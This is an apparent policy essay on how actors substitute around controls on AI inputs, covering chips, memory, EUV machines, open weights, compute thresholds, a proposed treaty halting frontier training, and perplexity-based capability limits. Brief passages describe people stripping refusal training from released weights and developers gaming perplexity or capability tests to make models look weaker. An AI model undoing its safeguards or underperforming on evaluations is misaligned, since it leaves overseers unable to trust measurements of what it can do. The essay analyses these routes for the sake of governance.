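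A company could protect its best model by not selling access to it, but it would give up the revenue. Distillers could still turn to open-weight models, which they can query as much as they like without anyone noticing. Kimi K3.1 Pro makes that option more attractive than it was a year ago. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October, Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only one closed model on its main index.

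### Why nobody can recall a published model

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) relays a common argument that governments should control chips instead of trained models because they can detect large computing sites, deny access to advanced chips and count operations. A trained model is a file, and once its developer has published it, thousands of people may have copies. Anyone else who wants the model can then get it from one of them without going through a supplier.

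Publishing the weights also removes most of the developer's safeguards. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model. AISI points out that none of this works on a copy running on someone else's computers. Before release, a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

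Deletion is hard to prove even for a model that nobody has published. Barnett notes that training normally creates many copies on different chips, and saved versions from earlier stages. A developer that deleted all of them could not prove it to a rival government. If only a limited group had received the weights, the authorities might prevent further spread but would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy. Barnett classes the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. After a release, governments could try to control the chips that run the model, which would mean monitoring even small clusters.

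A control on weights therefore has to work before publication. For a closed model, this means protecting the file from theft. For an open model, it means persuading or requiring the developer to test it before release, and either remove dangerous abilities or keep the weights private. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights, which would have left little time for an outside review.

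Washington has limited power over whether developers publish model weights, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If it stopped American companies from publishing weights, Chinese developers would lose little, since Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, is weaker than China's K3.1 Pro. Beijing could restrict its own companies, but its proposed export controls exempt technology already public through open-source releases.

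Keeping the leading models closed still gains some time. AISI treats the lag, four to five months on its latest figures, as a period in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

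## Which AI inputs are hardest to replace?

Besides chips, memory and chipmaking machines, an AI developer needs training data, skilled researchers and electricity. If it designs its own chips, it also needs chip-design software. The same questions apply to each input: how many suppliers there are, whether an alternative works at a useful scale, how much time and money it would take, and whether outsiders would notice the switch.

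### Training data

Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Much of this is text that developers scraped from the public web. The web has so many owners that no single owner can cut a developer off, though courts could make scraping more expensive. In November, Tobitt (2026) added a suit by Canadian publishers against Anthropic to *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, a running list of publishers' lawsuits and deals. Developers can also buy scraped text from data brokers. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) puts this resale business at about $1 billion.

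Licensed data is cheap compared with computing. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes Rob Kelly's records of these deals. One of the best known is News Corp's with OpenAI, worth $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, $50 million would cover about half a day of Anthropic's spending. The price of text could rise a great deal before it stopped a leading developer.

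The quantity of data may be a bigger problem than its price. Stanford HAI cites Epoch AI's projections that developers could use up the supply of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Epoch's 2024 estimate left out images, video and private messages. Kelly thinks anyone who says the models have run out of content is mistaken, because people record more of the world every year.

Synthetic data, which AI systems generate, is only a partial substitute for real data. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can make up for a shortage of real text in pretraining. Mixing synthetic and real data can speed up training five- to tenfold, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data alone. Purely synthetic data has worked for small models and for narrow tasks such as writing code.

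A shortage of public text would affect every developer, so no government could use it against a rival. But a company can refuse to share private data, such as what users write on its messaging service.

### Skilled researchers

ThePrint reports that the United States had 220,520 AI authors and inventors in 2025, followed by India with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520. The count omits China, the country that matters most here. China appears to have plenty of capable researchers, since it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to Stanford HAI.

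The number of researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. It fell by 80 percent in the last year, which implies that it was still at about 55 percent of its 2017 level a year earlier and that about half of the total fall came in the last year. More researchers still enter the country than leave it, according to Fortune (2026).

Governments have few ways to stop researchers from working for a rival. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that, apart from measures such as visas, civil liberties rightly limit how far governments can control people. Refusing a visa may even help the rival, because the researcher is then more likely to stay home.

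A country without enough researchers would need years to train them, and the jet engine programs show that a team's experience is harder to acquire than its qualifications. It is unclear how far chips could make up for missing researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure this inconclusive. It suggests that AI companies could measure it by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, or simply by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either.

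AI agents may already be replacing some research labor. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. But use could grow quickly without the agents replacing many people.

### Electric power

The world's AI data centers had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts in 2025, which Stanford HAI compares to New York State's peak demand. Most large countries generate their own electricity and can do so in several ways, so a foreign government has little chance to cut off their supply. In Fortune, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies listed power generation among China's advantages in AI. Huawei's Horinger data center suggests that this advantage helps little without enough good chips.

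Power is a more serious obstacle for a company, which may wait years for a large grid connection. The company can instead spread the work over several sites. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could divide a 10-gigawatt training run among a dozen sites, though Epoch AI, which published it, expects developers to build larger single sites first. Outsiders would notice either approach, because power lines and cooling equipment on that scale are hard to hide.

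### Chip-design software

Engineers lay out modern chips with specialized software called electronic design automation (EDA). Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, held 74 percent of the world market in 2024, according to the market research firm TrendForce. SemiAnalysis puts Synopsys's share at 100 percent for the most advanced designs, presumably because every such design uses at least one of its tools.

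In late May 2025 the US government ordered all three companies to stop selling to China without a license, then eased the restriction on July 3. The Wire China reports that even this short ban benefited Chinese software developers. Like the rare earth shortage of the same year, the ban ended too soon to show how well buyers could have managed in the long run.

TrendForce estimates that Chinese chip-design software met a little over 10 percent of the country's needs in 2024. Chinese designers could still buy American software then, so the figure partly reflects their preferences. TrendForce expects Chinese tools to improve fastest for older chips. Tools for advanced chips are harder to develop because the toolmaker has to work closely with the companies that design and manufacture them.

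CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* finds that American companies still dominate chip design software but are slowly losing market share. The harm from a longer software ban also depends on the controls on chipmaking machines, because a Chinese designer that has to use Chinese factories cannot make the most advanced chips anyway and has less use for the tools that only those chips require.

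### The ranking

The table ranks inputs by how hard they would be to replace for a large state, such as China, that wants to train a frontier model and cannot count on foreign suppliers.

| Place | Input | Suppliers | Reason for its place | Would outsiders notice a replacement? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EUV machines | One | Older machines make weaker chips at higher cost; a Chinese equivalent is unlikely before 2030 | Yes, once factories used it | High |
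| 2 | High-bandwidth memory | Three | Slower memory suits only some work; Chinese HBM may reach a useful scale around 2030 | Probably | Medium |
| 3 | AI chips in bulk | A few designers, mostly using one manufacturer | Huawei makes under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, but renting and smuggling fill part of the gap | Large data centers, yes | High |
| 4 | Advanced chip-design software | Three main firms | Chinese tools work best for older chips; nobody knows how long the rest would take | Hardly | Low |
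| 5 | Skilled researchers | Many countries | Training them takes years, but China already has many | Partly, from publications | Low |
| 6 | Training data | Very many | Better selection, licenses and some synthetic data help, at a small share of total cost | Hardly | Medium |
| 7 | Electric power | Mostly domestic | A state can build more plants within a few years | Yes | High for China |
| 8 | Published algorithms | Anyone | Nobody can withdraw them | No | High |
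| 9 | Released weights | Anyone with a copy | Nobody can recall them | No | High |

EUV machines rank above HBM because Chinese companies are much closer to making HBM. HBM would come first in a ranking by damage done this year, since the memory shortage currently accounts for most of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. Finished chips rank third because buyers can rent or smuggle them, which is much harder to do with an EUV machine because it needs its maker's engineers.

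The order of design software and researchers is close to a guess. Power would rank much higher for a country with a weak grid.

Only published algorithms belong low in the ranking. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, developers released 80 without their training code. A rival may have to rediscover the methods that leading companies keep secret, or hire someone who knows them, so those methods belong closer to researchers.

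### How the goal and the actor change the order

| Goal | Large state cut off from foreign suppliers | Company that can buy chips | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | EUV machines and HBM | Chips in bulk, then power | Out of reach |
| Match last year's models | Chips, but less so each year | Researchers | A recent released model |
| Serve millions of users | HBM | Chips in bulk, then power | Out of reach without a hosting company |
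| Run a downloaded model privately | Nothing scarce | Nothing scarce | A recent released model |

Each cell gives the input that would be hardest to replace. Chips matter less for matching last year's models because better methods keep lowering the compute required. Companies with enough chips then depend more on people who can apply those methods well.

HBM matters most for a restricted state that wants to serve many users, because generating answers depends heavily on fast memory. But developers are getting more work out of the same hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much work.

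Some military uses need very little computing power. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's armed forces use models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on processors about a fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200. For such systems, suitable training images may be scarcer than chips. The paper argues that limits on compute therefore protect only the high end of AI and leave dangerous military uses open.

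The argument holds for these specialized systems. The other main evidence for it is that Chinese companies trained strong language models on chips that complied with the export rules. That evidence is weaker, because the H800s that DeepSeek used were far from ordinary processors.

The contrast is sharpest between a state that wants to lead and a small group that only wants to run a model someone else has published. Suppose a control cuts the number of training chips each can get by 90%. A state that had planned to use a million H100s would have 100,000. At the rates of algorithmic progress that researchers have estimated, it would need about seven months to two years to reach the level it had planned for, and by then a rival with all its chips would have moved further ahead.

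The small group does no training. About 13 H100s can hold one of the largest open models, so two ordinary eight-chip servers would be enough. These would draw about 20 kilowatts by Sastry and colleagues' figures, roughly the average use of 17 American homes. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Even if nine-tenths of that disappeared, the group would need only about one part in 100,000 of what remained. It could also rent the chips for a few hours.

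Limits on training chips could still affect the group indirectly, because it depends on developers such as Moonshot to publish strong models. If those developers had fewer chips, the next model the group could download might be weaker or arrive later. The limits would not affect the models already on its computers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also distinguishes between actors. It proposes stopping terrorists and small pariah states by tracking chips and protecting model weights from theft, and restraining rival powers mainly through the threat of sabotage. Tracking would help against a hostile group that needed thousands of chips, but much less against one that needed 16. Protecting weights from theft would not help once a developer had published them.

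### Is compute still unusually governable?

Sastry and colleagues argued in February 2024 that governments can control compute better than any other input to AI. They gave four reasons: outsiders can detect large computing sites, owners can exclude others from using their chips, anyone can count chips and measure their speed, and very few companies make them. They rated compute "high" on all four properties and gave no "high" ratings to data, algorithms or talent. They acknowledged that their focus on deep learning, which needs a lot of computing power, biased their analysis toward compute.

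Their argument still holds for the largest training runs, but all four properties have weakened to some extent. The ability to count chips has lost the most value. Chips are as easy to count as before, but the count is a poorer guide to what a developer can do, because better algorithms and distillation lower the training compute needed for a given capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a count of training operations leaves out inference scaling. A count of inference compute would also become a poorer guide as better methods reduce the amount needed for a given result.

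Exclusion has been weaker in practice than in theory. A chip's owner can disconnect an unwanted user, but by ChinaTalk's estimates, smuggled and rented chips supply about half of Chinese companies' computing power. Most of that was rented, which the law allowed at the time, so it provides little evidence about whether governments can control hardware. In a more lasting change, open-weight models now trail the best closed models by only a few months, so someone without chips for training can still get most of the capability.

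The largest AI data centers have become easier to detect, while smaller ones have become harder to detect. Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that used dozens of megawatts, and companies have since planned single sites of more than a gigawatt. Satellite images still do not show what a data center is doing. Ansari cites software that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power and network use, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

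Training over the internet is the main threat to detection. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest projects of this kind used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the projects would have to gather an enormous number of chips from volunteers or small companies. Ansari is more worried and thinks governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade. In either case, rules that depend on finding large data centers will miss a growing range of smaller models.

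Supply has stayed most concentrated in EUV machines and chip manufacturing. ASML is still the only maker of EUV machines, and Stanford HAI reports that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Chip design has more competitors than it did. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of graphics chips for data centers at more than 90 percent, while Stanford HAI puts its share of all AI computing power at just over 60 percent. The two figures measure different things, but Google's own chips are a growing part of total AI computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, more than twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in the whole year.

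Google's growth as a chip supplier weakens Nvidia's hold on the market but not the US government's, because American export rules cover both companies' chips. A large Chinese supply would weaken the government's hold, since neither the United States nor its allies could withhold those chips.

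## How should AI controls allow for substitution?

Anyone who restricts an AI input can expect the targets to look for a way around the restriction. Designing a good rule therefore requires estimating which workaround will succeed first, and how soon. The estimate will differ greatly among export controls, laws that apply above a set amount of training compute, and proposed treaties to halt frontier training.

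### How much time can export controls buy?

| Restricted item | Quickest way round | How soon | What could end the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Renting abroad, smuggling | Months | Chinese chips in bulk, perhaps around 2030 |
| Rented computing | Hidden customers, more smuggling | Unknown; the rule dates from November 2026 | Chinese chips in bulk |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stockpiles, then slower memory | At once, then one to two years | Chinese HBM, perhaps around 2030 |
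| EUV machines | Older machines, more chips per system | Already in use | Chinese EUV machines, after 2030 |

Better algorithms weaken all four controls. Export controls might preserve a lead for as long as the gap in chips lasts, but they delay any particular capability for a much shorter time.

Supporters think the time that controls gain is worth having. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies build powerful AI quickly while blocking or delaying their rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the essay as an example of racing ahead while slowing opponents. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make Amodei's argument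 wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want tighter chip controls, but mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states. They expect major powers to threaten sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. Such sabotage works best against large, visible sites, so distributed training would weaken the threat.

The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks the American controls have worked reasonably well. However, he notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that even leading supporters don't expect the controls to stop China from developing frontier models. They hope to limit how widely China can use AI across its economy, because widespread use takes far more chips than training one model. Ball thinks China will inevitably develop a separate chip industry, and that the controls will then lose their value as a foreign policy tool.

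Chatham House argues that policy built around hardware is already out of date because developers now gain so much from better methods. It recommends three layers of control: thresholds on training compute, limits on what users can ask a model to do and how often, and identity checks by cloud companies. Avoiding all three is harder than avoiding one, but someone can do it by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own chips, because this involves no training and requires neither the developer's service nor a cloud company.

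Lind and Mastanduno object in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that controls tend to grow. The Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc began with finished products and spread to manufacturing know-how, partly because officials could not separate civilian from military technology. Ball describes the same pattern in AI, where within about two years Washington went from restricting a narrow range of chips for China to proposing rules for data centers around the world. Substitution helps drive this growth because each time a government blocks one route, buyers find another, and the government has to either extend the rule or tolerate the new route.

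Extending controls also strains alliances. When Washington applied its sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to European companies in the 1980s, European governments told the companies to ignore them. Restrictions on satellite technology led foreign manufacturers to avoid American parts, and American companies' share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005. Cooperation may be harder now because China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whereas trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded 10 percent of the allies' total. Lind and Mastanduno advise Washington to keep the list of controlled technologies short and avoid punishing allied companies.

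The drawback of a short list is that it leaves more substitutes available. Their advice makes most sense for a contest that lasts decades. If the United States needs only a few years, perhaps to get through a dangerous stage of AI development, it might reasonably accept more friction with its allies. Lind and Mastanduno themselves think chokepoints work best in the short term.

### Compute thresholds in law

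Several laws use training compute as a threshold for which models they cover. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Gupta and Reddie note. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26. These laws require developers to take steps such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents, but none of them bans training.

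The higher threshold is already becoming a worse guide to which models are most capable. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. They included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心. California's law also counts later training, such as fine-tuning, so some of these models could still cross the threshold if McCandlish's figure leaves that out.

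A fixed threshold can become too high to catch the dangerous capability that lawmakers had in mind, because better methods can produce that capability with much less computing. It also becomes too low as computing gets cheaper and more developers can afford to cross it. Ball warns that it will eventually cover smaller companies that can't cope with the paperwork.

How a compute threshold should change depends on the law's purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the few leading companies should rise as those companies use more compute, but one meant to catch models with a particular capability, such as helping someone build a weapon, should fall as better methods reduce the compute needed, so a single number can't do both. California's law deals with part of the problem by reserving its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

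Ball would regulate companies instead of models. He points out that the first reasoning models were clearly at the frontier but would not have met many thresholds, and that developers now change their models almost weekly. A leading company would be responsible for all its models, including those it uses only internally, and for its research practices. It could not avoid regulation by training more efficiently. The approach works less well against a newcomer that regulators have not yet noticed, or against someone who adapts a downloaded model.

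Specialized military systems fall below any plausible threshold. Gupta and Reddie cite a Chinese dataset for training a model to recognize radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Lowering the threshold enough to cover such a model would also cover a large share of ordinary academic research.

### A treaty to halt frontier training

Some researchers want governments to stop frontier training altogether. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft modeled partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have since produced a more detailed plan. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take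 decades.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would remain unrestricted. The ban would start at a hundredth of California's threshold and would have covered DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models.

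To enforce the limits, governments would put every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into a monitored data center. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Officials would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their AI projects.

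Under a narrower agreement, training the model somewhere else would be an obvious substitute. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. The six-month estimate may now be too high, since the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public models in December 2026.

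### Why the treaty would limit research

Compute and better methods can replace each other, so a treaty that froze only compute would become less effective each year. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. If methods improved by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that first required 10^24 operations would require about 4 × 10^22 after three years, and the same cluster could finish in about ten weeks.

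Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters. To keep the original level of protection, they would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, even a single H100 would exceed it. Eventually, the limit would cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

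The calculation assumes equally fast progress at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that small developers may gain less. However, developers catching up with a level that someone has already reached can progress much faster than a factor of 3 a year. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

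Sudden advances are a further danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. Inspectors can plan for a steady decline in compute requirements, but they might get no warning of such a jump. Someone could also find an approach outside deep learning that needs far less compute.

The agreement would therefore prohibit research aimed at more capable general-purpose models, as well as research that would make monitoring harder, such as work on better distributed training. It would exempt narrow applications like self-driving cars. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. The agreement would allow medium-sized training runs, but developers could use only approved methods in them, so an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden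 research. Scher and colleagues think policing this research is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it.

Barnett, who also co-wrote the plan, sorts the threats to it by how easily governments could undo them. A state that refuses inspections can later accept them. Finding chips after they have spread widely would be difficult, and reversing algorithmic progress would be almost impossible. This difficulty is his main reason for acting early, since nobody knows in advance which discovery or shipment would make restraint unworkable.

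### Objections to the treaty

The first difficulty is cheating. States may refuse to let rivals inspect military data centers or secret research programs, and researchers may move to countries that don't cooperate. Barnett thinks there are so few top researchers that a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret program without anyone noticing. But Iraq's nuclear program employed thousands of scientists, and foreign governments did not know its extent. As a last resort, Barnett suggests, states could switch off their chips and let rivals check. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties even though they deeply distrusted each other.

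A country could also break the agreement openly. Because it would still have its chips, it might make rapid progress before others could react. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and the factories would stretch the time needed for that progress to a decade or more, but they decided against it so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI.

Limits on research would interfere with scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues call them "controversial and normally a bad idea" but point to precedents in nuclear and chemical weapons. The nuclear precedent is mixed, since Union Carbide expected secrecy about centrifuges to delay industrial countries by only about three years. AI researchers publish freely and can test many of their methods with only a few chips. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, interviewing human researchers will reveal much less.

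Governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race is worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This answer will persuade only those who think that superintelligence is a real prospect and that someone might be able to control it.

The treaty would also deprive people of whatever future models could have done for medicine, science and the economy. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, along with the harm to investors and the end of America's lead, because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who puts the risk much lower could reasonably prefer a shorter pause or none. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, and that no government is ready to sign the treaty.

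### Reviews and adjustable thresholds

Officials could make controls easier to judge by stating the delay they want. For example, a chip rule might aim to keep a rival's training compute below a tenth of America's for three years. Reviewers could then check whether the rule met that aim. Gupta and Reddie argue that American policy has lacked such a test because it never defined the harm it was meant to prevent. When the Commerce Department announced it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomatic relations but did not discuss how anyone might misuse AI.

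Regular reviews help only if they are quick. In the 1980s, the Commerce Department's foreign availability reviews took 16 months on average. In that time, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls more than fourfold if methods improve threefold each year, and more than 20-fold if they improve tenfold. A useful review of an AI control would have to look for different methods as well as other sellers of the same product.

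Legislatures can write laws that are easier to update. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and designate a model that falls below it. California's law requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but these take effect only if legislators adopt them. The Montreal Protocol's "adjustments", which tighten limits without a new round of ratification, would suit a treaty on compute. Scher and colleagues want members of their proposed agreement to be able to change its thresholds after it takes effect.

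Writing a fixed schedule for lowering the compute threshold into law would be risky, because researchers' estimates of how fast methods improve range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Two years after lawmakers set a threshold of 10^26, the equivalent figure would be about 10^25 if methods improved threefold each year, 10^24 at tenfold, and 3 × 10^22 at sixtyfold. Regulators would do better to measure what models can do at different levels of compute.

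Gupta and Reddie propose that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, design tests for dangerous capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and military targeting. A secure public computing facility would host the models, and chipmakers would have to provide new hardware for testing before they could export it. If a cluster of mid-range chips proved able to find software vulnerabilities automatically, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds immediately. Gupta and Reddie admit that developers could tune their models to such tests. Evidence that a capability exists may also come too late to stop it from spreading.

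Governments also need to watch for routes that no rule covers yet, as Iraq's return to electromagnetic enrichment showed. In AI, these might include large distributed training runs, unusually capable small models and new sources of fast memory.

Blocking a visible source of computing power can push users toward a hidden one. Barnett would encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, because rented chips stay in large data centers that governments can find. The American rule of November 2026 pushes Chinese companies away from renting. It may reduce their computing power, but those that turn to smugglers will be harder to monitor.

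### Limits on capability

A government or an industry could also limit what AI models can do, whatever inputs went into them. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a version of this in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026, a commentary with the same title). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits.

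The measure they suggest is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended earlier that month. It shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gave probability p_i to each of the N tokens that actually came next, then:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p_i)

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The perplexity is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better.

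A perplexity limit handles one kind of substitution well. A developer that replaces chips with better pretraining methods or better data still lowers its model's perplexity, so it still reaches the limit. A member of METR quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred perplexity to compute for this reason, but wasn't sure it was the right measure.

Developers could still improve their models after pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to OpenAI in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the measure an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes them capable. Kaplan also argues that a limit would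 push developers toward more reinforcement learning and that they could easily game the measure. A developer might, for instance, train less on the kinds of text used in the test, so that its model looked weaker than it was.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52 percent as fast (95 percent range, 35 to 75 percent) as they did for the best open-weight models overall. If this held under a limit, a capability that was two years away would take nearly four. Ivanov treats that delay as the most a limit could achieve. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into the later stages, which might then advance faster than they do now. Ivanov also doubts whether the result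 would apply to closed models.

A limit would also have to cover unreleased models. Kaplan's figures included three, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic chose to publish it. Satellites can find a large data center, but inspectors would need access to the model and a test text its developer had never seen to check its perplexity.
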